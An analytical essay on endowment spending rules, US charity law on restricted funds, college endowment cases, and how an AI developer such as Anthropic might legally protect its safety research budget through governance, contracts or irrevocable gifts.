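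The reason is that losses do more harm than equal gains do good. Suppose the fund gains 40 percent in one year and loses 20 percent in the next. Those two returns have an average of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent, just as in the example. But $100 grows to $140 and then shrinks to $112, which is a compound return of only 5.8 percent a year. Investors call the gap between the average and the compound return volatility drag. It is roughly half the square of the standard deviation, so here it is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The long-run growth rate is then

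average return − volatility drag − inflation − payout = 10 − 4.5 − 3 − 4.5 = −2 percent a year.

If many funds followed this policy for 50 years, the median fund would lose about 63 percent of its real value. The average would grow about three and a half times, because a few very lucky funds would become enormous. An institution has only one fund, so the high average offers it little protection. Dybvig compares the policy to betting the whole endowment on a horse at fair odds, which also preserves capital on average.

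"Almost certain" applies only over a very long time, however. In this example, the chance that the fund is worth less than it started with is about 68 percent after 50 years and 75 percent after a century, and it doesn't reach 99 percent for about 1,200 years. The example also depends on an unusually volatile portfolio. With the other numbers unchanged, the growth rate would be positive for any standard deviation below about 22 percent, and the diversified portfolio in Elm Wealth's calculations has a standard deviation of about 14 percent. But a fund made up of one AI company's shares, like the one Anthropic has announced, could easily be more volatile than Dybvig's portfolio.

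Philip Dybvig and Zhenjiang Qin later developed the argument in *How to Squander Your Endowment*. Its main result, according to Mork and colleagues, is that a fund that spends its whole expected real return every year will almost surely dwindle to nothing, even though its expected value stays constant. Norway wrote a version of this spending rule into the policy for its $1.3 trillion oil fund.

### Spending the compound return

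The remedy is to base the payout on the compound (geometric) return instead of the average return. In Dybvig's example, the compound return is about 5.5 percent, which leaves 2.5 percent to spend after 3 percent inflation. A $10 billion fund would pay out $250 million a year instead of $450 million, and the median fund would keep its real value. But because the investments are so volatile, there would still be a 37 percent chance of losing more than half the real value over 50 years.

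When investments are less volatile, trustees can keep the median payout level with a smaller cut to the spending rate. Elm Wealth considers a portfolio with an average real return of 5.1 percent and a compound real return of 4.2 percent. If the trustees spend 5.1 percent a year, the median payout falls by about 40 percent over 50 years. If they spend 4.2 percent, it stays level.

Whether a rule uses the average or the compound return also affects how trustees invest. If they can spend the average return, they can raise this year's payout by buying riskier assets, which have higher average returns, while the effects of the added volatility come later. Campbell and Sigalov show that an investor who must spend exactly the expected return will take more risk when safe interest rates fall. They prefer a rule based on the compound return, although it still leaves trustees some temptation to take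 more risk.

Dybvig also proposed a stricter protection, under which the trustees aim never to cut the payout. They put enough money in safe assets to fund the current payout forever and invest only the rest in shares. Suppose safe assets earn 3 percent after inflation and a $10 billion fund starts by paying out 1.5 percent, or $150 million. Paying that forever takes $5 billion in safe assets, so the other $5 billion can go into shares. If the shares lose half their value, the whole fund falls by 25 percent, as in the earlier example, but the payout stays at $150 million in real terms. If the shares rise by 40 percent, the fund reaches $12 billion. The trustees then raise the payout to $180 million and move another $1 billion into safe assets to guarantee the higher amount.

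However, $150 million is less than a third of what a 5 percent rule would pay at the start. Dybvig tried letting the payout decline by up to 5 percent a year, which allows a much higher starting rate, but the results looked almost the same as those of an ordinary smoothed rule. The strategy also does badly when markets repeatedly rise and fall, because the trustees keep selling shares after falls and missing part of the recovery. For a safety team, it might make sense to protect core salaries this way and accept more risk with the rest of the budget.

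Even a payout that preserves the fund may not be the best one. *Shortfall Aversion* (Guasoni, Huberman and Ren, 2015) adopts Tobin's equal weighting of present and future generations, which economists call having no time preference. With that assumption and a typical aversion to risk, Elm Wealth calculates that its example fund should spend only 1.6 percent a year. Saving more now makes later payouts larger, and trustees with no time preference have no reason to discount them. Trustees who discounted later benefits by 7 percent a year should spend 4.2 percent. So treating generations as equals doesn't necessarily mean giving each the same payout, and by this calculation a fund that spends 5 percent strongly favors the present generation over future ones.

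All of these calculations start from an estimate of future returns, which may be too high. Dybvig cites a study of share returns in many countries from 1921 to 1996, in which American shares earned 4.3 percent a year after inflation but the average across countries was 0.8 percent. Trustees who base their estimate on American history are using one of the markets that did best.

### Which prices the fund has to keep up with

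Whether an endowment keeps its real value depends on which prices it is measured against. A consumer price index tracks what households buy, such as food and rent. Universities mostly pay for the work of academics and administrators, so the Commonfund Institute compiles a separate Higher Education Price Index. In the figures Avery and colleagues use, that index rose by an average of 2.48 percent a year between 2008 and 2022. US consumer prices rose by about 2.2 percent a year over the same period.

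That gap would reduce what a fund could buy by only about 4 percent over the 14 years, but small gaps add up over the life of an endowment. If university costs rose one percentage point faster than consumer prices for 50 years, a fund that had kept pace with consumer prices would buy 39 percent less than at the start. To avoid that, the trustees would have to lower the payout rate by about one percentage point, for example from 5 percent to 4.

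In a spending rule that adjusts for inflation, the choice of index also determines how fast the payout grows. A payout tied to consumer prices slowly falls behind the institution's costs, while one tied to university costs keeps up but draws more from the fund.

New gifts can keep an endowment growing even when its investment returns don't cover both its spending and rising costs. The 187 private colleges in Avery and colleagues' sample earned an average of 7.3 percent a year on their investments and spent 5.1 percent. The remaining 2.2 percent was slightly less than the rise in university costs. Their endowments still grew much faster than those costs because donors added another 3.3 percent a year. A company that endowed its safety research once and never added to the fund would not have this help.

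Even an accurate price index tracks only the cost of doing the same things. Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns* points out that institutions often expand their programs, so their budgets grow faster than inflation and an endowment that only keeps pace with prices pays for a shrinking share of the budget. Tobin's standard allows this, because it requires the endowment to sustain only the present set of activities. A shrinking share would be much harder to accept at an AI developer, given how fast spending on compute has grown.

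### Whether market value should set the payout

Three of the four rules use the fund's market value, which Garland thinks is a mistake for a fund meant to last forever. Someone saving for retirement needs to know what their shares will sell for, but a permanent fund may never sell most of its shares, so its trustees need to know how much cash the shares produce. Garland wants trustees to estimate a fund's "fecundity", meaning the cash it can pay out this year and still be able to pay the same real amount in later years.

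Garland's best evidence is how far share prices can move out of line with dividends. At the end of 1980, an investor had to pay $22 for shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to get $1 of annual dividends. By the end of 1999, the price was $88. Under a 5 percent rule, a fund receiving $1 million in annual dividends would therefore have been worth $22 million and able to spend $1.1 million at the end of 1980, but worth $88 million and able to spend $4.4 million at the end of 1999. A three-year average offers little protection against swings this long. After inflation, share prices fell by more than half between 1968 and 1982, and again between 1999 and 2008.

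Before the late 1960s, many endowments spent whatever they received in interest and dividends. This tempted trustees to buy assets with high income now and poor growth later. Partly to remove that temptation, a 1969 report for the Ford Foundation recommended spending a percentage of a three-year average instead. Garland wants to avoid the temptation too, and proposes rules that use dividends or company earnings as a guide to the payout without requiring trustees to spend exactly what comes in.

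Siegel sets out the main objection in the foreword. In standard finance, an asset's market price is investors' best estimate of all the cash it will ever produce, so trustees who ignore the price discard information. A rule that follows dividends or earnings can also spend too much, relative to the fund's value, when prices are low and may stay low, whereas a rule that follows market values can spend too much when prices are high and about to fall. An earnings rule would also have kept payouts close to their 1982 level through much of the 1980s, while share prices soared, because earnings didn't rise sharply until almost a decade later.

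Dividends aren't a dependable guide to real income either. Garland cites a study of 19 national markets since 1900, which found that dividends failed to keep up with inflation in 10 of them. Elm Wealth objects that a portfolio's dividends reflect companies' policies rather than the trustees' attitude to risk or to the future. Spending only the interest and dividends from its example portfolio would have meant a payout of 1.4 percent in 2021.

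I find Garland's criticism of market values more convincing than the proposed replacement, at least for a fund that a young technology company might set up.

Such companies often pay no dividends for years, so a fund that held its founder's shares would have no cash income to spend under a dividend rule. The trustees would have to sell shares to pay anyone, and the number of researchers the fund could support would depend on the sale price.

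## What stops an institution from spending its endowment's principal?

A board that adopts a spending rule can usually vote to change it, so the rule alone does not protect the principal. In the United States, state law on charitable gifts sets a firmer limit. Most states have enacted a version of the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), or UPMIFA. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers appointed by state governments, drafted it as a model for every state to adopt. According to the law firm Shipman & Goodwin's guide, *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA)*, the act has almost totally replaced an earlier one from 1972.

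UPMIFA is stricter about what a charity may spend a gift on than about how much it may spend each year. A fund for safety research would need protection against a board diverting the money and against a board spending it too fast, since either could ruin the fund.

### The donor's restriction

Under UPMIFA, a fund counts as an endowment only if the written terms of a gift prevent the charity from spending all of it immediately. These terms can be in a will, a letter or a fundraising appeal, as long as the donor and the charity both knew them, or should have known them, at the time of the gift. A donor's letter asking a university to keep $10 million permanently for safety research would therefore bind the university if it accepted the money, but a spoken request would not.

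UPMIFA's definition of an endowment fund excludes board-designated funds, which are "assets that an institution designates as an endowment fund for its own use". Trustees must invest these prudently, like the rest of a charity's money, but UPMIFA's limits on spending and on changing a fund's purpose do not apply. According to NCCUSL's comments, the institution may be able to lift a restriction it placed on such a fund, subject to its internal rules and its directors' general duties.

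A university's endowment often includes both kinds of money. Amherst College classed about 26 percent of its $3.8 billion endowment as board-designated on a tax form for 2021–22, which Avery and colleagues reproduce. Its trustees could presumably release that part, nearly $1 billion, without asking a donor or a court.

UPMIFA would not cover money that an AI developer set aside for its own safety team, because the money would be for the developer's own use and because the act covers only institutions that operate exclusively for charitable purposes. Any protection would have to come from company law or a contract. To place the money under a donor's restriction, the developer would have to give it to a separate charity and put the restriction in writing. The charity would then hold a true endowment, and its trustees, not the developer's executives, would decide how much to pay out.

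### How much the trustees may spend

UPMIFA sets no fixed limit on payouts. A charity may spend as much of an endowment as it "determines is prudent" for the fund's purposes and intended duration. The people who decide must act in good faith and with the care an ordinarily prudent person would take in their position. They must also consider, where relevant, the fund's duration and preservation, the purposes of the fund and the institution, economic conditions, inflation, expected returns, the institution's other resources and its investment policy. A court reviewing the decision must judge it on the facts at the time it was made.

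NCCUSL assumes in its comments that trustees will try to maintain the fund's purchasing power, but the act does not require them to set aside any particular sum as principal. If a donor tells a charity "to preserve the principal intact," those words make the fund permanent but leave the yearly payout to the trustees' judgment. A donor who wants a numerical limit has to state one, such as a yearly payout of 3 to 5 percent of the fund, and a charity that accepts the gift must follow it.

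States can also adopt an optional clause that presumes a charity acted imprudently if it spent more than 7 percent of an endowment's value in one year. That value is averaged over at least the previous three years, using valuations made at least quarterly. The charity can respond with evidence that the spending was prudent, for example because it had spent nothing for three years to save for a building. Whoever brings the case still has to persuade the court that the spending was imprudent.

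The clause does little immediately after a crash because it measures spending against the fund's average value over three years. In the earlier example of a $10 billion fund that lost a quarter of its value, the inflation rule paid out $515 million, which was 6.9 percent of what remained but only about 5.6 percent of the three-year average. If the trustees kept raising the payout with inflation, they would cross the 7 percent line in the third year, about 25 years before the money ran out.

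NCCUSL's drafting committee debated the clause at length before making it optional. Supporters thought it would discourage overspending and give attorneys general a benchmark. Critics worried that boards would treat spending up to 7 percent as safe, even though the evidence before the committee suggested that few funds could sustain more than 5 percent. Massachusetts had had a similar rule since 1975. Kansas's drafting committee left the clause out, and the New Jersey Law Revision Commission (NJLRC) recommended that the state's legislature do the same.

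### When a fund falls below the original gift

The 1972 act let charities spend an endowment's investment gains as well as its interest and dividends, as long as the spending was prudent and came only from the value above the fund's "historic dollar value". That value was the total of all gifts to the fund, each valued when the donor made it, with no adjustment for inflation.

Over a long period, this floor protected very little. Suppose a donor gave $1 million, and 30 years later the fund was worth $3 million and prices had doubled. The fund would need $2 million to buy what the original gift could buy, but the floor would still be $1 million. Only the trustees' prudence would protect the other half of the gift's real value.

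The same floor could be too strict for a new fund. If a donor gave $1 million just before a crash and the fund fell to $800,000, the fund was "underwater", and the charity might be unable to spend anything from it for several years. Charities got conflicting advice about whether they could at least spend the interest and dividends. If a charity thought it could, it was again tempted to invest for income rather than growth.

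UPMIFA removed the floor, so a charity can now spend from an underwater fund if that is prudent. At a rate of 4.5 percent, the $800,000 fund would pay out $36,000. This flexibility would matter a great deal to a new safety endowment, which would have no past gains to absorb a loss. Under the old rule, a market crash in its first year could have left the researchers without pay.

The drawback is that the principal now depends more on the trustees' judgment. NCCUSL's drafters did not expect charities to run down their funds, because most had spent less than the 1972 act allowed. But they were less sure about small charities, and suggested that states could require any charity with less than $2 million in endowments to give the attorney general 60 days' notice before spending its funds below their historic dollar value.

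### Changing what the money is for

UPMIFA gives a charity four ways to change a donor's restriction:

| Route | When a charity can use it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's consent | Whenever the donor agrees in writing | The donor and the charity |
| Court order on how the charity manages or invests the fund | The restriction is impracticable or wasteful, impairs the fund's management, or no longer suits circumstances the donor did not foresee | The court, after notice to the attorney general |
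| Court order on the fund's purpose | The purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful | The court, after notice to the attorney general |
| The charity's own decision | The same kinds of problem, but only for a fund worth less than $25,000 and more than 20 years old | The charity, 60 days after notifying the attorney general |

Lawyers call a change of purpose cy pres, old French for "as near as possible". The new use must be consistent with the charitable purposes in the original gift. In NCCUSL's example, a college that closes its nursing school might use its nursing scholarship money for other students, but could not build a football stadium with it. Needing cash elsewhere is not one of the listed grounds, although a college close to failure may be able to argue that its restrictions have become impracticable.

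The state attorney general represents the donor's wishes and the public's interest, and can sue a charity that diverts money from its purpose. NCCUSL decided not to require charities to notify donors, partly because old donors can be hard to find. According to NCCUSL's comments, the people who depend on a fund lack the enforceable rights that beneficiaries of a private trust have. A researcher who saw an endowed safety team's money going elsewhere could alert the attorney general, but probably could not sue.

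For an AI developer, the weakest point is that a donor can consent to lifting the restriction on its gift. Suppose a developer gave a charity $1 billion for research on controlling future models and then fell behind a rival. The developer and the charity could agree to lift the restriction without going to court. The developer could not take the money back this way, because the money would still have to serve the charity's charitable purposes. But the charity could move it from safety to medical uses of AI, for example, if its charter covered both. To rule this out, the developer would probably have to give up its power to consent in the original terms of the gift.

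Those terms would also have to settle what happens if the research ends. UPMIFA allows a gift to revert to the donor if the charity ceases to exist or the fund's purpose fails. Under such a clause, a developer short of money would get its gift back if the safety research became impossible, and the developer might control access to the models the researchers needed.

### Hiram and Avila

A charity usually holds its restricted funds itself, so the restriction does not physically stop it from spending them. *Cash-strapped colleges are draining their endowments to survive* (Rembert, 2026) describes how Hiram College in Ohio, with 1,000 students and multimillion-dollar deficits, took more than $47 million from a $56 million endowment. The withdrawals, which the college treated as loans, included money that donors had set aside for specific purposes. David Haney was surprised to learn of the loans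 when he became president in 2020. Hiram is now notifying its donors, working with the state attorney general's office and negotiating a repayment plan.

Almost 200 private colleges borrowed from restricted funds in 2025, up from roughly 130 four years earlier, according to the consulting firm Perspective Data Science. The firm's founder said in Institutional Investor's *As Higher Ed Struggles with Funding, More Small Schools Turn to Restricted Funds* that some did so by accident. No law requires a college to keep restricted money in a separate account, so a college that runs short in the summer may pay its bills with whatever is in the bank and discover at the next audit that it spent restricted money. A safety endowment could avoid this by keeping its money with an outside custodian that releases only the approved payout.

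Avila University in Kansas City went to court first, and in 2023 it won approval to loosen the restrictions on 97 funds worth $6.4 million in total. The average fund held about $66,000, well above the uniform text's $25,000 limit for acting without a court. Avila's chief operating officer, Andy Jett, told Rembert that the move had been "pretty far down the list of things that we tried", that the university's finances have since improved, and that it hopes to replenish the endowment.

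Avila's restrictions required the university to try other options and then satisfy a judge. Hiram's restrictions gave the attorney general grounds to intervene, but only after most of the money was gone, and Hiram, which owes that money, had been unable to cover its ordinary costs. Other colleges, including Martin University in Indiana and Notre Dame College in Ohio, have drawn down their endowments and closed anyway.

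### When trustees protect the fund too well

At richer universities, trustees may protect an endowment at the expense of the work it exists to support. After losses, many of these universities pay out less than their own rules call for, but *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) found no matching increase after gains.

In the 2012 revision of their working paper, Brown and colleagues used data on payouts from 1993 to 2009 at about 200 American universities that grant doctorates. Those years included the collapse of technology shares in 2001–02 and the financial crisis of 2008–09. They compared public universities with other public universities in the same state and year, and private with private, after allowing for each university's usual behavior. A state budget crisis, for example, would therefore affect both of the public universities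 being compared.

The study measured gains and losses against each university's budget, because a bad year for investments matters more to a university that relies heavily on its endowment. If a university with a $1 billion budget has a $1 billion endowment that loses 10 percent, the loss equals 10 percent of its budget. Most universities in the study based payouts on an average of past endowment values, so a loss during the year should not have affected that year's payout.

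But at the 69 universities whose exact formulas Brown and colleagues knew, a loss equal to 10 percent of the budget did lower the payout relative to the formula, by roughly half a percentage point of the endowment's value. For the university in the example, that would be about $5 million out of a normal payout of $50 million. Gains had no significant effect.

Legal limits do not seem to explain the cuts. Many states still had the 1972 act for much of this period, and it could have forced universities to pay out less from underwater funds. When Brown and colleagues allowed for this in their larger sample, the main result hardly changed. They also cite evidence that universities typically didn't raise payouts from board-designated money after losses, although the 1972 act allowed it.

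The cuts came almost entirely from universities whose endowments were within 10 percent of their value when the current president took office. More than two-thirds of endowments had the university's president on the investment committee. Brown and colleagues think presidents may be reluctant to let the fund shrink below the size they inherited, since their pay and prestige can depend on it. Critics call this behavior "endowment hoarding".

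Universities reduced their staff after endowment losses. After a loss equal to 10 percent of its budget, a university had 2.9 percent fewer tenured and tenure-track faculty that year than otherwise expected, and the number fell by a further 6.1 percent the next year. In the year of the loss, the number of support staff fell by 6.5 percent and the number of maintenance workers by 4.3 percent, while the number of administrators didn't change significantly. The investment losses may have caused some of these cuts, but most of the effects were larger where the endowment was close to its value at the start of the president's term.

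In *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, Rosen and Sappington (2016) dispute the charge of hoarding. They object mainly that Brown and colleagues counted any gain as a positive shock, even an expected one. About three-quarters of the observations were positive, including many ordinary years, while the negative ones came mostly from two severe crashes. Comparing the two groups could make universities look more sensitive to losses than they are.

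Using data on more than 700 institutions, Rosen and Sappington instead predicted each endowment's value from its previous two years and the type of university, and counted only the difference from that prediction as a shock. Shocks had no significant effect on payouts in the same year. In the following year, payouts rose after good shocks about as much as they fell after bad ones.

This weakens the claim that universities hoard in general. It is a less convincing answer to the finding about crashes, because Brown and colleagues compared payouts directly with some universities' own formulas. Crash years are also when a safety team would most need a dependable payout. Rosen and Sappington's results don't show much smoothing either. They estimate that a 10 percent surprise changed the next year's payout by about 13 percent, when a three-year average should have changed it by only about 3 percent.

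### Federal cuts and a higher tax

In 2025 the federal government froze or cancelled many university research grants. Congress also raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private endowments from 1.4 to 8 percent, starting with tax years that began in 2026.

Some of the wealthiest universities responded by borrowing and cutting costs. Harvard arranged to borrow $750 million in April 2025, shortly before the government froze more than $2 billion of its grants. In May it committed $250 million of its own money to the affected research. Stanford cut $140 million from its budget and laid off several hundred people. Both had endowments worth tens of billions of dollars, though donors had restricted much of that money to other purposes.

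Colleges with endowments of up to $100 million spent 5.5 percent of them in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 4.9 percent for all colleges, Institutional Investor reported. Federal cuts were part of the reason, but these colleges also faced higher costs and lower tuition revenue.

A donor's restriction can't protect a fund from taxation. If an endowment earned 7.7 percent a year and all of it counted as taxable income, an 8 percent tax would reduce the return by about 0.6 percentage points. The trustees would have to lower the payout rate by about the same amount to preserve the fund's real value. The tax could also encourage spending, because the tax rate depends on a university's assets per student. The College Fix's *Trump endowment tax pays off for poorer students* (2026) describes a New York Times opinion piece that presents the tax as a welcome incentive to spend more on students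 instead of stockpiling investments.

### The case for holding back

Trustees can reasonably defend cutting the payout after a loss. If a fund's shares have halved in price, it must sell twice as many to pay the same salaries, and it will miss any recovery in the shares it sold. A fund that pays out less has more left to invest while prices are low. Institutional Investor's *Are Endowments Contrarians?* reports research finding that university endowments tend to invest after market crises, which many other long-term investors fail to do.

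Trustees also can't know in the middle of a crash how long it will last. If they cut the payout, they can restore it later, but spent principal is hard to replace. Future researchers can't object if trustees spend too much now, so someone has to look after their interests. Haney, the former president of Hiram, thinks many small colleges borrow from their endowments because they expect their finances to improve, which in most cases doesn't happen.

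The economists Fischer Black and Robert Merton argued instead that a university should treat its endowment partly as insurance, which in Merton's model can mean paying out more when other income falls. Brown and colleagues found no consistent sign that universities did this. An AI safety team might need that insurance more than a university does, because its ordinary budget would be at greatest risk when the developer fell behind. If the fund's trustees also cut the payout then, the team could lose money from both sources.

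UPMIFA would not prevent this, because it sets no minimum payout. Federal law requires private foundations that mainly give grants to pay out 5 percent of their investment assets a year, but Rosen and Sappington note that universities face no such rule. A donor to a safety endowment could write a minimum into the gift, as in NCCUSL's example of a payout between 3 and 5 percent whatever the investments earn. The trustees could then cut the payout in a bad year, but not below 3 percent.

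## Can a company bind its own budget in the same way?

A company can put money beyond its own reach, but usually only by giving up ownership of it. UPMIFA enforces terms that a donor and a charity have agreed. A developer that sets a safety budget has made no such agreement and still owns the money, so it can change its plan for spending it.

### The legal status of a budget line

A budget gives managers permission to spend, but it doesn't change who owns the money. If a developer budgets $1 billion for safety research, the money stays in the company's accounts with the funds for chips and rent, and the safety team has no legal claim to it. Managers can usually move money between teams within limits that the board sets. Even if the board approved the safety budget itself, a majority of directors can lower it at the next meeting. They can't easily promise never to reconsider, because Delaware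 law, which governs most large American companies, gives the board a continuing duty to manage the business.

Creditors can also reach the money. Suppose a developer fails with $4 billion left, including $1 billion in an account marked "safety", and owes $10 billion to creditors who hold no collateral. They will recover 40 cents on the dollar if the account counts as the company's property and 30 cents if it doesn't, so they will certainly claim it. The label gives a bankruptcy court no reason to refuse them.

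A university's board-designated fund has a similar legal weakness, since the board can release it at will. In practice it is somewhat safer, because it has its own balance and spending rule. Trustees who want to take extra money from it normally have to vote, and the smaller balance will show in next year's accounts. They must also spend whatever they release on the university's charitable purposes. At a company, managers can shrink a safety budget without a vote by leaving jobs unfilled or giving all the new chips to other teams. A developer could set up a visible fund like a university's, but its directors could still release the money for a product launch.

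Compute is even harder to keep separate. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. While the shortage lasts, managers have to keep choosing between safety researchers and other teams. A company also can't save unused chip time for a bad year, as trustees can with unspent cash.

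### What a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance its stated purpose against stockholders' financial interests. In its October 2026 share-offering filing, Anthropic defines that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware's statute makes this duty easy to satisfy. A director's decision about how to strike the balance meets it if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Suppose the directors halve the safety team's compute to keep up with a rival. They could argue that a developer that falls behind will lose its influence over how the industry treats safety. Many people would disagree, but a court would probably not find the argument irrational.

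Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company they need to own, alone or together, 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in an offering that closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), so about 24,000 shares would have been enough at that price. Some employees presumably own that many, and a safety researcher who did could in principle sue over a cut to the team's budget. Members of the public an unsafe model might harm can't sue under this duty, and the state attorney general doesn't supervise the company's money the way they would a charity's.

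The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit. The statute doesn't require the report to include a figure for safety spending.

### Who could defend the safety budget at Anthropic?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors through a special share, Class T, though one of those four seats requires an additional approval. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms, after giving notice to a board committee (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

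Another special share, Class F, gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the general votes, which lets them choose who fills the other three seats. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, new stock can't dilute this share. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes follow the split among the public's shares. It lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

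None of these votes sets a budget. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees thought safety research was getting too little compute, they could advise the board to change the allocation. If the board refused, the trustees could replace directors until a majority agreed with them, but that would be a drastic response to one quarter's cut. The new directors would also owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so the trustees couldn't order them to restore the compute.

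The founders can't set a budget with their votes either, because stockholders elect directors and approve certain major changes but don't run the business. The founders have more direct power over the budget as executives. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, Daniela Amodei is the president, and both sit on the board.

The trust's majority also depends on keeping its board seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied vote, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had opposed the other three over the safety budget.

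It is less clear what the trust can block on its own. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German from just before the filing, reported that the trust could stop important decisions under provisions Anthropic had not disclosed. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Cutting one team's compute is a far more ordinary decision, and I doubt any such provision would cover it.

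Stockholders can also overrule the trust. When Anthropic set up the arrangement in 2023, it explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the charter of early October, which allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. loops therefore inferred that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

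*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees get their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters. Because it can be overruled, the trust is a weaker guardian than an endowment's trustees would be. The people who could overrule it run the company or work there, and many own its shares. They may well care more about safety than outside investors do, but a safeguard against competitive pressure shouldn't depend on the people who feel that pressure most.

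The trustees may not see the research budget as their concern. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair runs a global health organization, and the other three trustees in October were former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. They are independent and well respected, which matters if they ever have to confront management, but none of them made their name in AI safety research.

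The board's safety and risk committee is a closer fit for the job. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, named the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. loops lists both among the directors the trust elected. If the board required management to get the committee's approval before cutting the safety budget, the team's funding would be defended by people who were not also responsible for the next launch. But the full board could later withdraw the requirement.

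### From a board resolution to an irrevocable gift

A developer that wanted to bind itself more firmly could choose among several legal devices. The table starts with the weakest.

| Device | Who can undo it | Who can sue | What happens in insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors | Stockholders, but only if directors breached a duty | Creditors can take the money |
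| Charter clause | The directors and stockholders, by the majorities the charter requires | Stockholders | Creditors can take the money |
| Contract with an outside party | The company and the other party, by agreement | The other party | The company can usually abandon the contract and leave the other party with a claim for damages |
| Escrow | The company and the other party, by agreement | Either party | Money owed to the other party is usually safe, but creditors can claim whatever is due back to the company |
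| Irrevocable transfer to a trust or charity | Nobody at the company; a court can sometimes change the terms | The trustees and the attorney general, and in many states the donor | Creditors can't take the money unless a court reverses the transfer |

A board resolution could require that safety research receive at least 10 percent of research compute each quarter. Directors could repeal it within a week, but only by a recorded vote. This would have helped at OpenAI, where senior managers could turn down the Superalignment team's requests one at a time. It wouldn't help much if a rival's release had frightened the directors as well as the managers.

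A **charter clause** is harder to change because Delaware normally requires the board to propose an amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting power to approve it. Anthropic's founders, with 50.1 percent, would meet that threshold alone, so the clause would need a higher one. The company already protects its governance this way. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. A charter could also give the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over any reduction in the safety share of research compute. This seems the most promising option for Anthropic short of giving money away, because the trust already exists and has no profits to lose.

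The clause would have to define safety research, though, and a charter would make a bad definition hard to correct later.

A **contract** lets someone outside the company sue if the company breaks its promise. Since 2024, Delaware has expressly let companies promise a stockholder that they won't take certain actions, or won't take them without someone's consent. A developer could therefore sell a single share to a safety charity and promise not to cut its safety budget without the charity's approval.

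The difficulty is finding a remedy that a court would enforce if the developer broke its promise. If a developer promises a university 1,000 chips for a year and delivers 200, the university has lost something that a court can value. If the developer promises a charity that it will spend money on its own researchers and then doesn't, the charity has hardly lost anything. The contract could set a fixed payment for a breach, but courts refuse to enforce one that is far out of proportion to the likely harm. They are also reluctant to supervise a company's research spending for years. They would probably be more willing to enforce a fixed payment to another safety group, roughly equal to the shortfall.

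Anthropic has already bound much of its future budget by contract, but for compute rather than safety. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its suppliers have contractual rights that determine when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on the company. But if revenue falls short, Anthropic will have to pay its suppliers or renegotiate with them, whereas it can cut a safety team's budget without asking anyone outside. The compute contracts therefore push cuts toward unprotected spending such as safety.

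In bankruptcy, a company can usually reject a contract that it hasn't finished performing. The other party can then claim damages, but it has to wait with the other creditors and may get only a small fraction of what it is owed. **Escrow** reduces this risk because a third party, usually a bank, holds the cash and releases it when agreed conditions are met. A developer could deposit two years of safety salaries and have the bank pay them out each month once an auditor confirmed that the team was still doing the agreed research.

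Escrow works well for sums of this size over a few years, but it is less suitable for a permanent fund. If the agreement requires the bank to return the balance when the team closes, a developer short of cash has a reason to close the team. The agreement should send the balance to another safety organization instead.

An **irrevocable transfer** comes closest to a true endowment. Once a developer has given $1 billion to an independent charity, the charity owns the money and the developer's later directors can't take it back. They could still cut the company's own safety budget in response.

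A developer should endow safety research while it is rich, because its creditors may be able to recover a gift made when it is in trouble. A bankruptcy court can reverse a transfer from the previous two years if the company was insolvent, or became insolvent as a result, and didn't receive reasonably equivalent value in return. A gift brings in no payment, so it meets the last condition. State laws usually extend the period to about four years.

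Stockholders can also object to a very large gift. Delaware lets companies give to charity, but in *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), the court asked whether the amount was reasonable. It used the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, then 5 percent of income, as a guide. A public benefit corporation has a better argument for giving more, particularly if its charter authorizes the gift.

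Calling a fund a trust doesn't guarantee this protection. Many companies hold executives' deferred pay in a rabbi trust. Managers can't take the money back for ordinary spending, but the company's creditors can still claim it if the company becomes insolvent. A safety trust on the same terms would protect the budget through a change of management but not in a bankruptcy.

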